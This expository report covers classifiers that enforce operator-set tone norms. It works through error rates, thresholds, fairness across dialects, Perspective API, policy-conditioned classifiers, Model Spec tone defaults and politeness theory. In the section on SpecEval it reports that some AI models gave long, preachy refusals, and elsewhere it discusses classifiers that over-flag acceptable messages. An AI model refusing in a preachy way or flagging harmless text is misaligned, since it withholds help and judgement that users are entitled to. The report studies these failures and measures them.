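# Reliability and Fairness of Classifiers That Enforce Operator-Defined Tone Norms

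## What a tone norm is and what its classifier can get wrong

A tone norm is a written rule about manner of speech, such as "no insults", "no condescension" or "keep it professional". Unlike a ban on medical advice, it doesn't restrict the subjects a writer may discuss. Objectionable tone and objectionable content often occur together, but either can occur alone. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) had three annotators (people who label material to train or test a classifier) mark 2,030 internet memes for rude or dismissive tone and, separately, for content that attacks groups or democratic pluralism. About 13% of the memes had only the rude or dismissive tone, and 6% had only the hostile content.

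Websites have long relied on volunteer moderators to enforce their tone norms. Companies now write similar rules for products that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and leave much of the enforcement to tone classifiers, which are systems that decide whether a message breaks the norm. Some are scorers that engineers trained on thousands of labelled messages. Others, called policy-conditioned classifiers, are language models that take the written rule and the message as input and return a label.

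The developer is the company that trained the language model. The operator deploys the model, for example as a shop's help chatbot, and sets its instructions, including any tone norm. The user talks to the model. Companies use these terms differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how the company wants its models to behave, uses "developer" for a customer who builds a product on those models, which this report calls an operator. OpenAI ranks an operator's instructions below its own and above the user's, and it places tone among the settings that are easiest to change. By default, its models should be courteous and sound like a colleague. An operator can set a different tone, and a user who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting back without having to ask for one.

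An operator can enforce a tone norm at two points: on what users write, whether to the model or to each other, and on what the model replies. Either check can run outside the model, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement as separate layers of the product. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, sells a filter that checks both users' prompts and the model's responses. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, its "Insults" category includes mocking and belittling language. The same sentence can matter at one point and not at the other. A customer who types "that was useless, just give me the command" to a chatbot has hurt nobody, but the same words from a chatbot to a customer would be a problem. *AdaGuard* (2026), a system that turns a policy into detailed guidelines for a classifier, therefore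 uses an evaluator model to check that a guideline for users' messages does not also cover the model's replies, or the reverse.

### One rule and three messages

Suppose a software company runs a support forum where customers answer one another and a language model drafts some of the replies. The forum has the rule "Remove messages that are rude or condescending". Three messages arrive.

- The blunt request comes from a customer who learned English as an adult: "Your guide is wrong. Step 3 fails. Give me the correct command."
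- The tease passes between two regulars who are friends. It is in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak: "Bruh, you a clown lol. You been had the fix, it's right there in your logs." In AAE "been had" means that the friend has had the fix for a long time. The friend laughs and thanks the writer.
- The put-down goes to a woman who has run servers for fifteen years and has just reported a real bug: "No worries, this can be a lot to take in! Maybe ask someone with a technical background to sit down with you."

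Rudeness, incivility and condescension are close in everyday speech but are defined differently here. Rudeness is behaviour that people take as offending against how they expect or want others to treat them. This follows the linguist Jonathan Culpeper's definition of impoliteness, one of many collected in Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*, and it makes rudeness depend on how people judge behaviour in a particular situation. In Culpeper's example, shouted bad language may be extremely impolite toward an older neighbour in a quiet street and unremarkable in a football crowd. Incivility is a disrespectful tone in the discussion itself. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), a study of quarrels on the code-sharing site GitHub, uses a definition under which the tone must be "unnecessarily disrespectful" toward the forum, its participants or its topics. Condescension is talking down to someone.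 *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) describes it as the speaker presuming a higher status than the listener, and the listener presuming that this is wrong. Condescension need not be openly negative, which is one reason annotators find it harder to label than an insult.

Some readers will find the blunt request rude because it has no "please" or thanks, but it shows no contempt, and a person asking for help is hardly talking down to anyone. The tease contains a word that is uncivil on its face, yet nobody in the exchange takes offence. The put-down contains no uncivil word, but it is the only one of the three that condescends.

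Directness is easy to confuse with disrespect, and some researchers distinguish the two in their definitions. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove several personas from language models, including an "impolite" one, and their descriptions separate each persona from traits, such as directness, that do not count as expressing it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, faced a related problem with comments that were unpleasant but not abusive. A typical example in its *Welcome Wagon* (2018) begins "This error is self explanatory." Later that year, Stack Overflow (2018) gave users separate flags for rude or abusive comments and for unfriendly or unkind ones.

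Suppose the forum's operator, after reading the whole thread, would keep the blunt request and the tease but remove the put-down. A classifier that relies mainly on curt phrasing and insulting words would get all three wrong.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can flag an acceptable message or miss one that breaks the rule. Suppose the forum receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 break the rule. If the classifier flags 38 of the 950 acceptable messages, its false-positive rate is 38/950, or 4%. If it misses 20 of the 50 that break the rule, its miss rate is 20/50, or 40%.

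Moderators using the same system receive 68 flags, 38 of them wrong, so more than half of their queue wastes their time. This happens even though the false-positive rate looks small, because acceptable messages outnumber violations nineteen to one.

*The Unfriendly Robot* (Punyon and Montrose, 2020) describes a classifier trained at Stack Overflow on comments that users had flagged as offensive. Between July and September 2019, it flagged 15,564 of 1,715,693 new comments. Moderators accepted 43.9% of those flags, compared with 60.4% of the flags that people raised. The 8,731 rejected flags amounted to about half a percent of all comments. Moderators accepted 73% of the flags from a retrained version (25,695 of 35,341), a higher rate than for the flags people raised.

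Misses are much harder to count, because nobody reviews the messages that no one flagged. Before the robot, moderators had upheld flags against 0.105% of comments. When Punyon and Montrose asked moderators and volunteers to rate random comments, the median rater called 3.5% unfriendly, 33 times the upheld share. With the retrained robot in service, people and software together raised the upheld share to 0.78%. If the raters' 3.5% is right, more than three quarters of the unfriendly comments still stayed up. That estimate may well be too high, since the raters saw the comments with little context and had been told to look for unfriendliness.

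Most trained scorers produce a number, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags a message. Suppose the forum's classifier gives the tease 0.80, the blunt request 0.55 and the put-down 0.30. A threshold of 0.50 flags the tease and the blunt request and misses the put-down. Raising it to 0.70 stops flagging the blunt request. Lowering it to 0.25 catches the put-down but flags the other two messages as well. No threshold classifies all three correctly, because the classifier scores the put-down below the two acceptable messages. Moving the threshold reduces either false positives or misses while increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

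Commercial products let operators set this trade-off. In AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, the operator chooses a filter strength for users' prompts, and a higher strength makes the filter more likely to stop harmful content. Punyon and Montrose first chose the threshold that scored best on their test data, then adjusted it after colleagues had monitored the flags for a few weeks.

### What follows a flag

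Stack Overflow's robot could only flag comments. A moderator then accepted the flag, which removed the comment, or declined it, which left the comment up. Classifiers also score comments on Facebook, where the possible outcomes are no intervention, hiding the comment or deleting it (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023). A milder use of a classifier is to warn users, as in a trial on the customer forum of Roon, a maker of music software. The administrators switched on Perspective, a toxicity scorer backed by Google. According to the thread *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity on the Forum*, a user whose post is suspect gets a message before publishing it, and the moderators get an alert if the user publishes it anyway. The administrators used the thread to collect false positives.

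Penalties can apply to a user's account as well as to a message. Under the *Code of Conduct* of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, moderators can suspend users, who may appeal. A draft code of conduct from Stack Exchange listed deletion as the typical response to a subtle put-down such as "This is obvious, just Google it", and expulsion as the typical response to disruption that continues after moderators have asked the person to stop.

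When the classifier flags a model's reply, the operator's software can withhold the reply or have the model rewrite it. This is usually harmless, but a gentler rewrite may weaken a plain warning that a command will erase the customer's disk.

Misses also harm people other than the writer. Punyon and Montrose point out that the person addressed reads an unfriendly comment once or twice, while dozens or hundreds of others see it later. In one of the company's surveys, about 10% of respondents named unfriendliness as the most frustrating or unappealing thing about the site, making it the most common answer. On the invented forum, a false positive on the blunt request leaves a customer with a broken installation and no answer, while a miss on the put-down may drive away a user who reports real bugs.

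### Agreement, reliability, validity and fairness

All these rates assume that we know which messages are acceptable. In practice, annotators decide, and their agreement is usually measured with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 messages and call 10 of them condescending. They both call the same 5 messages condescending and agree that 85 are fine, so they agree on 90. If each had instead labeled 10% of messages condescending at random, they would agree on 82 on average. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means full agreement.

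So 90% agreement can be mediocre. In the meme study by Herrmann and colleagues, the two expert annotators agreed on incivility 88% of the time. Their kappa was 0.77, far higher than in the invented case, because 44% of the memes were uncivil and the annotators would have agreed much less often by chance. One of the experts and a trained non-expert agreed 71% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.39. When 57 Stack Overflow staff rated 3,992 comments as fine, unwelcoming or abusive, their agreement on a related measure was also 0.39. Four of the staff found nothing unwelcoming, and three objected to more than one comment in five.

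Such disagreement limits what anyone can claim for a classifier, and it helps to distinguish three properties. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to computing, relays a shorthand for the first two: reliability is "can it be repeated?" and validity is "is it right?"

A tone classifier is reliable if it gives the same message the same answer on a second run or under a reworded prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) had a model judge 200 items twice by the same method, and only 81.5% received the same label both times, though the model was judging reasoning, not tone. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the answer letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" while keeping the policy and messages the same. On one benchmark, the swap lowered the false-alarm rate of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, from 26% to 4% but raised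 its miss rate from 6% to 46%. Stronger models may be more consistent, but an operator can easily check by running the same messages through twice.

A classifier is valid if its answers track the quality named in the rule. A program that flags every message containing "clown" is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid detector of rudeness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which examines language models as judges, ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error, which repetition will not expose. Sometimes there is no settled right answer to track. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky to the same item. One labelled it intolerance, for targeting Christians, and the other labelled it rude, for its crude language. When the models disagreed, human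 annotators judged which had decided better, and the annotators' agreement (kappa) was only 0.27. *Measurement and Fairness* recommends spelling out which understanding of a contested quality one is measuring, and "rude or condescending" on its own does not do that.

A classifier's errors are fair when they fall evenly on different groups of speakers. An average error rate can hide unfairness. If 100 of the 950 acceptable messages are in AAE, and 21 of the 38 wrong flags fall on them, the false-positive rate is 21% for the AAE messages and 2% for the other 850, but the forum's dashboard still shows 4%. Evenness alone doesn't make a classifier useful, because a program that flagged one message in 25 at random would treat every group alike without distinguishing acceptable messages from unacceptable ones.

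Unfairness often starts as a failure of validity. *Measurement and Fairness* describes a study of American health programmes for patients with complex needs, which used the cost of patients' care to estimate their need for it. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one of the models only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Similarly, a tone classifier that treats the word "clown" as a sign of disrespect will be wrong mostly about people who use it with their friends.

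## How a written tone norm becomes a decision

The forum's operator has a rule, "Remove messages that are rude or condescending", and needs a yes or no for every message. The operator can use a scorer built on someone else's definition of rudeness, or give a language model the written rule along with each message. For replies drafted by the forum's own assistant, the operator can also put the rule in the assistant's instructions and hope that few drafts need to be flagged. Rewording the rule has no effect on the scorer, but it sometimes changes the language model's decisions more than it should. The effect on the assistant is hard to see without a further test.

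### Scorers with the rule built in

Perspective API, which Roon's administrators switched on for their forum, became the standard scorer of this kind. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day.

An operator's software sends Perspective a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw's model computes these from the text alone, without the operator's rule, the earlier messages, or any information about the writer and the person addressed. An operator who wants to ban condescension but tolerate swearing can only choose which scores to use and where to set the thresholds.

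It is also a little unclear what the score measures. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but told annotators that either condition was enough. They add that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a message, a limit missing from its documentation, so an insult at the end of a long post would not have affected the score.

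The score is easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled it against a collection of comments in which half were toxic. Suppose the tease scores 0.80, and suppose this does mean an 80% chance of toxicity when half of all messages are toxic. The message's text has then raised the odds from even to 4 to 1, a factor of 4. On the invented forum only 5% of messages break the rule, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. An operator who took 0.80 for near-certainty and removed messages with that score would mostly be removing acceptable ones.

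Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Operators who tuned a threshold for Perspective will have to tune a new one, because a score of 0.70 from another scorer may not mean the same thing.

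Researchers lose a tool for their work as well as a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training text for language models. Using Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to evaluate the model can hide Perspective's mistakes. If it wrongly scores a harmless way of talking as toxic, the filter removes that language, the model rarely produces it, and Perspective then scores the model well.

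Some of these papers also measured the wrong thing. One test that the review cites compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of political incivility. As with the forum's put-down, no threshold solved the problem. The best one gave an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught, and a perfect score is 1.

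Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored six published techniques for making language models less toxic. The results changed by different amounts for different techniques, and the researchers found no announcement that explained why. Hartmann and colleagues describe a rescoring of a widely used set of prompts in which about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, roughly halving the number that counted as toxic. An operator who kept the same threshold through such an update could have seen flags drop sharply even though users' behavior had not changed.

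*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper that aims to persuade researchers to build and govern their own instruments. Its case against Perspective is still strong on the points above, though some of them also apply to other classifiers. Most classifiers of the period ignored context, and the paper reports that Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests but still did badly in absolute terms. The paper also reports that researchers could measure disparities between groups but not explain them, because Jigsaw disclosed little about its data and annotators. Nobody will be able to rerun the old experiments after December, so the team has released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve some of the record.

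### The rule as part of the input

With a policy-conditioned classifier, the operator can change the rule by editing a text file. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such classifiers for anyone to download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes them as versions of its general-purpose gpt-oss models with extra training in reasoning from a policy.

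The operator sends the policy and the message. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, with effort set to low, medium or high, and then returns a label. The operator can require the label in a fixed format that other software can process. The operator can also include the rest of the thread, which would show that the woman in the put-down had just reported a real bug.

In OpenAI's main test, the larger model reached a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3%. Each test message came with several policies, and the model scored a point only if its labels were right under all of them. If errors were independent across policies, 92.6% accuracy on each of ten policies would produce about that score, as would 86% on each of five. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, and errors probably cluster on hard messages, in which case accuracy on a single policy would be lower than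 these figures suggest. The 46.3% score therefore can't be converted into an accuracy for a single policy.

The score is more useful as a comparison. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b got 32.5% on the same test, so the extra training helped a good deal. GPT-5, a larger model, got 43.2% in its reasoning mode, and an internal OpenAI classifier got 52.2%. On two public collections of moderation data, where scoring was not all-or-nothing, the larger safeguard model's F1 was 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI reports no test of condescension, or of any other rule about manner alone.

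OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content deserves a closer look. A forum that copied this arrangement would need to check what the fast classifier lets through. If that classifier relied on swear words, a put-down without any would never reach the model that could recognise it.

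A model trained for a fixed policy can miss content outside that policy. *Safety-Flag* compared general-purpose language models with four "guards", models trained specifically for moderation. All four guards flagged acceptable items less often than the general models did on average. But the guard ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items in a test that covered a wider range. There is no particular reason to expect a guard trained on threats and sexual content to detect condescension.

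OpenAI also tested the models on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. At high effort, the larger safeguard model answered 80.9% correctly on average, ranging from 60.2% in Yoruba to 85.3% in Spanish. OpenAI notes that this doesn't directly assess classification under a policy. A model could pass a chemistry exam in Korean and still misjudge which verb endings are insolent toward an older customer. The report's test for social bias also consisted of answering questions, so neither result shows how often the classifier wrongly flags Korean speakers or any other group.

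The model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it flagged a message. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. If the reasoning cites a rule against sarcasm and the forum has no such rule, the flag needs a second look even if it happens to be correct.

### Adding one clause

A policy-conditioned classifier given the rule "Remove messages that are rude or condescending" has to fill in the meaning of "rude" and "condescending" from its training, because the rule defines neither word. Under this rule, it could classify the blunt request ("Your guide is wrong. Step 3 fails. Give me the correct command.") either way. It might conclude that the message is rude because it contains two complaints, a command and no "please", or that it isn't rude because the writer criticises a guide and not a person.

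Now the operator adds the sentence "Bluntness alone is not rudeness." The table shows what should happen to the forum's three messages and to two others that test the limits of that sentence. The decisions were worked out by hand from the rule, not taken from a model's output.

| Message | Original rule | With the clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blunt request | Flag or keep, depending on the reading of "rude" | Keep | It is blunt and nothing else |
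| The tease ("you a clown lol") | Flag if the classifier sees only this message, keep if it sees the friend's thanks | No change | The doubt concerns an insulting word, not bluntness |
| The put-down | Flag, at least if the classifier sees the thread | No change | It is gently worded and condescending |
| "Your guide is wrong, you idiot." | Flag | No change | It is blunt and also insulting |
| "This is obvious, just Google it." | Flag | No change | The clause excuses bluntness, not condescension |

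The clause should change only the decision on the blunt request. If the classifier still flags that request, the clause has failed. If "you idiot" or "just Google it" now passes, the classifier is applying the clause to anything brusque. The clause won't stop the classifier from flagging the tease, which would take either the rest of the conversation or a separate provision about joking between friends.

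An operator can check this on real traffic by running a few hundred old messages under both versions of the rule and reading every message whose label changed. Labels may also change even when a rewording doesn't change the rule's meaning, so the operator has to know how often that happens before attributing the changes to the new clause.

### Rewording that should not matter

*Safety-Flag* measured this directly, although for rules about unsafe content rather than tone. It gave four small language models items from three safety benchmarks, first with the standard instructions and then with a paraphrase of them. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model's most common type of error, such as over-flagging, stayed the same.

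The rates were much less stable. On one benchmark, the paraphrase cut the false-positive rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model, from 97% to 49%. The rates of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model of similar size, moved by at most four percentage points on any of the three benchmarks. Sensitivity to wording evidently varies a lot between models, so an operator has to measure it for the model in use.

Swapping the answer letters had stronger effects. Gemma-2-9B also went from over-flagging to under-flagging on a second benchmark, made up of adversarial prompts, where its false-positive rate fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, shifted in the opposite direction. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

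A preference for one letter would explain both patterns. In the standard instructions, A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". Gemma flagged too much under these instructions and too little when the meanings were swapped, as a model that favors A would. OLMo behaved like a model that favors B. Operators can check for this preference by running each message with both letter assignments. If swapping the letters changes the decision on a message, the rule didn't determine that decision.

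Repeating a prompt would not reveal the problem, because a classifier can give the same answer every time even if that answer depends on incidental phrasing. The models in *Safety-Flag* had nearly identical error rates across three random seeds (standard deviation at most 0.012) because the software always took each model's most probable answer. The benchmark ran the paraphrase and swap tests only on small models from 2024.

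The forum operator can use a paraphrase as a baseline for measuring the bluntness clause's effect. Suppose that rewording the original rule as "Delete any message that is condescending or rude" changes 30 labels out of 500, and adding the clause changes 35. The clause then has no visible effect beyond the noise from rewording. If the paraphrase changes only 4 labels and the clause changes 35, nearly all of them on curt requests, the clause is having its intended effect.

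### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Operators often choose between classifiers by comparing their accuracy on a test set, which can mislead because classifiers with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Qwen2.5-32B got 86.4% of items right and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini got 85.6%. Qwen wrongly flagged 18.6% of acceptable items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%.

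These rates put limits on how often the two models disagreed. Qwen flagged some items that gpt-5.4-mini let through, amounting to at least 8.9% of all acceptable items (18.6 minus 9.7) and at least 10.7% of all harmful ones. Since the test was half acceptable and half harmful, the models must have disagreed on at least about one item in ten, and on as many as 28% if they never made the same mistake. Two classifiers that are each 86% accurate can agree on everything or disagree on more than a quarter of messages, and their accuracy scores don't show which. When they disagree about a user's message, its removal depends on which product the operator bought.

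The two models would also no longer be nearly tied in accuracy on realistic traffic, because violations are much rarer there than in the test. If both models kept the same rates of false flags and misses on the forum's 1,000 messages, 50 of which break the rule, Qwen would wrongly flag 177 messages and miss 4 violations, for 181 errors. The other model would wrongly flag 92 and miss 10, for 102 errors.

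Counting errors treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad, and an operator may not see it that way. *Safety-Flag* compares models with a simple formula for the average cost per message:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of messages that break the rule, and λ is the number of false positives considered as bad as one miss. With π at 5%, Qwen's extra false positives add 0.95 × 0.089, or 0.085, to its weighted error. Its lower miss rate subtracts 0.05 × 0.107 × λ, or 0.0054λ. The two are equal when λ is about 16, so the forum should prefer Qwen only if letting one put-down through is worse than wrongly flagging about sixteen customers. That may be true if a flag only sends the message to a moderator, but it is much harder to defend if a flag deletes the message. These error rates come from safety benchmarks and would be different for tone,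 but the operator could repeat the calculation with rates from its own forum.

Another response is to let the software decide only the clearer cases and leave the rest to moderators. The probability a language model assigns to the answer "flag" can serve as a confidence score. All six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* were overconfident, so a score of 90% could not be taken literally, but ranking items by confidence still helped. When Qwen2.5-32B decided only the half of the items it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. With the same restriction, OLMo-2-7B's error rate fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

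### Tone rules in the assistant's instructions

For the forum's own assistant, the operator can write "never be rude or condescending" into the instructions that accompany every conversation. The model bases its reply on those instructions, the conversation and its training. It outputs only the reply, without a label or score, and the reply's tone may or may not follow the rule.

The operator's instruction modifies defaults that the developer has chosen. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec puts every style default at one of the two lowest of five levels of authority, so an operator may change any of them. Curiosity and a sense of when to keep an answer short are among the "user" defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. The defaults that the assistant be professional, warm and not condescending are "guidelines", which context can override implicitly. OpenAI's example is a request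 to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, an operator whose game features a sneering villain need not explicitly permit condescension.

The guideline on condescension also covers patronizing, dismissive and judgmental language, and it asks the assistant to help without over-explaining. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says Massachusetts is their favourite state. A reply breaks the guideline if it puts "state" in quotation marks and explains that Massachusetts is properly a commonwealth. So does a reply that substitutes "commonwealth" without comment, which OpenAI calls a subtle but unnecessary correction. This standard is much finer than a ban on insults, and few operators would think to write it down.

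OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The notes mention new principles for teenage users, guidance on false premises and some small edits, but no change to the tone defaults.

An operator's instructions outrank the user's, so if the operator asks for formal language, the assistant should use it even when the user writes in slang or asks it to loosen up. But OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so operators can't assume that replies will follow their instructions.

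*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well developers' models follow the developers' own published rules. The researchers split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, such as "be rationally optimistic". For each statement, the language model GPT-4.1 invented situations that would strain the rule and wrote prompts for them, and the researchers kept 20 prompts. Sixteen models answered the resulting 2,360 prompts. Other language models judged the answers, acting as policy-conditioned classifiers. Each judge received the statement with examples of good and bad replies and returned true or false.

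The main measure, "three-way consistency", is the share of a model's replies that a judge model from the same company accepts under the rules in that company's document. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. A judge might favour replies from its own family of models, but averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar scores.

Models should do better in everyday use than in these tests, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad replies. Google's low score may be partly due to its document, a 2022 set of rules for an older research chatbot called Sparrow. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. OpenAI has since published its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

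OpenAI's rule on refusals at the time asked for a brief apology and a brief statement of inability, normally in one sentence, and prohibited preachy refusals. Ahmed and colleagues found this rule straightforward to judge. OpenAI's models did well on it. Anthropic's models did better overall on OpenAI's document but poorly on this rule, because many of their refusals were long and included commentary that could come across as judgmental. "Preachy" is as vague as "condescending", but a judge can check the length of a refusal.

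The other statement concerned imminent harm. It required the assistant to try to prevent real-world harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, which would have served the rule's purpose of preventing harm. The judges followed the detailed wording instead and marked all of these responses as non-compliant, and the low scores made the models look indifferent to people in danger.

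Ahmed and colleagues conclude that developers should write their statements more precisely. That seems only half right. Detail helped in the rule on refusals because a short refusal is usually less preachy. But the statement on harm was already quite detailed, and its details worked against its aim and misled the judges.

Tone norms can go wrong in the same way. For example, the guideline advises helping without over-explaining. A customer who has never opened a terminal asks the forum's assistant to go through every step, and it does, including where to find the Enter key. A judge following the guideline's wording could mark that reply as condescending. The same reply would actually be condescending to someone who has run servers for fifteen years, so a judge can't tell the two cases apart from the reply alone.

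## What politeness theory says rudeness depends on

Since the late 1970s, linguists have tried to explain why the same words, like those in the step-by-step reply, can help one person and insult another. Most of their explanations start from face, the public self-image that a person claims in an interaction and wants others to respect. The sociologist Erving Goffman made face a theoretical term in the 1950s. On his account, people present themselves in a certain way, for instance as competent, and others either go along with this or undermine it. The forum's put-down undermines it by treating an experienced administrator as a beginner.

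Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a general theory on this idea in a 1978 essay, reissued as the book *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). They had found close parallels in how speakers of English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal construct polite sentences, and they traced the parallels to two wants they took to be universal. These are positive face, the want to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the want to act without others imposing.

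A face-threatening act is an utterance that by its nature endangers either want. Orders, requests and advice threaten the hearer's negative face because they press the hearer to do something. Criticism, disagreement and insults threaten the hearer's positive face. Speakers can also threaten their own face, for example by apologising. In the forum's blunt request, "Your guide is wrong" threatens the helper's positive face by criticising their work, and "Give me the correct command" threatens the helper's negative face by telling them what to do.

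By this definition, most of what happens on a support forum is face-threatening, because customers ask for things and helpers tell them what they did wrong. A tone norm can't sensibly ban all of that, so it has to regulate how people do it.

### Five ways to ask

Brown and Levinson sort the possibilities into five strategies. Someone who wants a support ticket closed could:

- say so baldly: "Close this ticket today."
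- use positive politeness, which appeals to the hearer's wish to be liked: "You've been brilliant on this one. Let's get it closed today!"
- use negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "Sorry to chase, but could you possibly close this ticket today?"
- go off record, with a hint that the speaker could later deny: "This ticket has been open for a while."
- say nothing.

The greater the threat, the further down the list a considerate speaker goes. But nobody minds a bald "Your headlights are on!", because it is urgent and in the hearer's interest. The same is true of "Don't run that command" on the forum, if the command would erase a customer's disk.

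Brown and Levinson express the size of the threat, or its weight W, as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer. P is the power the hearer has over the speaker. R is how great an imposition the act is in the culture concerned. Each gets a value on a short scale, here 1 to 5.

Suppose a support agent sends "Close this ticket today" to a colleague who has shared a desk with them for years, and closing tickets is both agents' job. Then suppose a contractor in their first week sends the same message to the head of engineering, who would have to drop other work to do it. The scores below are invented.

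| | Agent to agent | Contractor to head of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Social distance (D) | 1 | 4 |
| Hearer's power over speaker (P) | 1 | 5 |
| Imposition (R) | 1 | 3 |
| Weight (W) | 3 | 12 |

The words are the same in both columns, but the weight is four times as great in the second. Between the agents, the bald version is fine, and the apologetic one might even seem odd. From the contractor, the bald version would probably come across as rude. If the head of engineering sends the sentence to the contractor instead, D stays at 4 and P falls to 1. R also falls to 1 if closing tickets is the contractor's job, which makes W 6, half the weight of the same message sent the other way.

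A classifier that receives only the text gets the same four words in both cases, without D, P or R, so it must give the two messages the same score. If the operator wants to keep one and flag the other, neither a different threshold nor a better model with the same input can separate them.

Some messages do contain clues. "Hey Sam" suggests a small social distance and "Dear Dr Okafor" a larger one. Hearers also infer the size of a request from its wording, so they expect a large favour when a close friend begins "I'm so sorry to ask you this". But these clues show how the writer sees the relationship, which writers can misjudge or misrepresent. An operator could supply better evidence from its own records, such as each person's role, how often the two have talked, and who is responsible for the ticket. A policy-conditioned classifier could take these facts as input along with the rule.

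The formula is more useful as a checklist of such facts than as a calculation. Brown and Levinson give no unit for distance or power, and a single total hides differences that matter. A stranger asking for the time and a friend asking for a large loan could both have a total weight of 7, yet people would word the two requests differently. Brown and Levinson also meant the formula to predict how speakers phrase things. Using it to predict rudeness requires a further assumption, that hearers take offence when the wording is much more direct than the weight warrants, and the theory doesn't define how much more.

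*Politeness: West and East* (Leech and Larina, 2014) describes the linguist Geoffrey Leech's distinction between absolute politeness, which people can judge from a sentence out of context, and relative politeness, which depends on the norms of a group or situation. On the absolute scale, "Can you help me?" is more polite than "Help me" and less polite than "Could you possibly help me?" On the relative scale, a sentence can be too polite as well as not polite enough. "Could I possibly interrupt?" is very polite on the absolute scale, but it may sound coldly sarcastic when said to relatives who won't stop talking. A text-only classifier can at best estimate absolute politeness, but most operators who ban rudeness care about relative politeness.

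### Is the theory Western?

Brown and Levinson's critics have mostly objected to negative face. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) argued that Japanese speakers care more about their position in relation to others in the group, and the group's acceptance, than about personal territory. When meeting someone for the first time, they commonly say *doozo yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, roughly "please treat me well". Under Brown and Levinson's definitions, this request threatens the stranger's negative face. But Japanese speakers regard it as good manners, because the speaker takes the humbler position and honours the other person by depending on them.

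Sachiko Ide (1989) disputed the idea that politeness is always a strategy. She distinguished a speaker's deliberate choices from what she called discernment, which means using the form that one's social position and the setting require. A Japanese student who mentions that a professor has read a book uses an honorific verb for the professor's reading, even if the professor is absent and the student isn't asking anyone for anything. The student performs no face-threatening act, so the formula does not apply, yet a plain verb could still be impolite.

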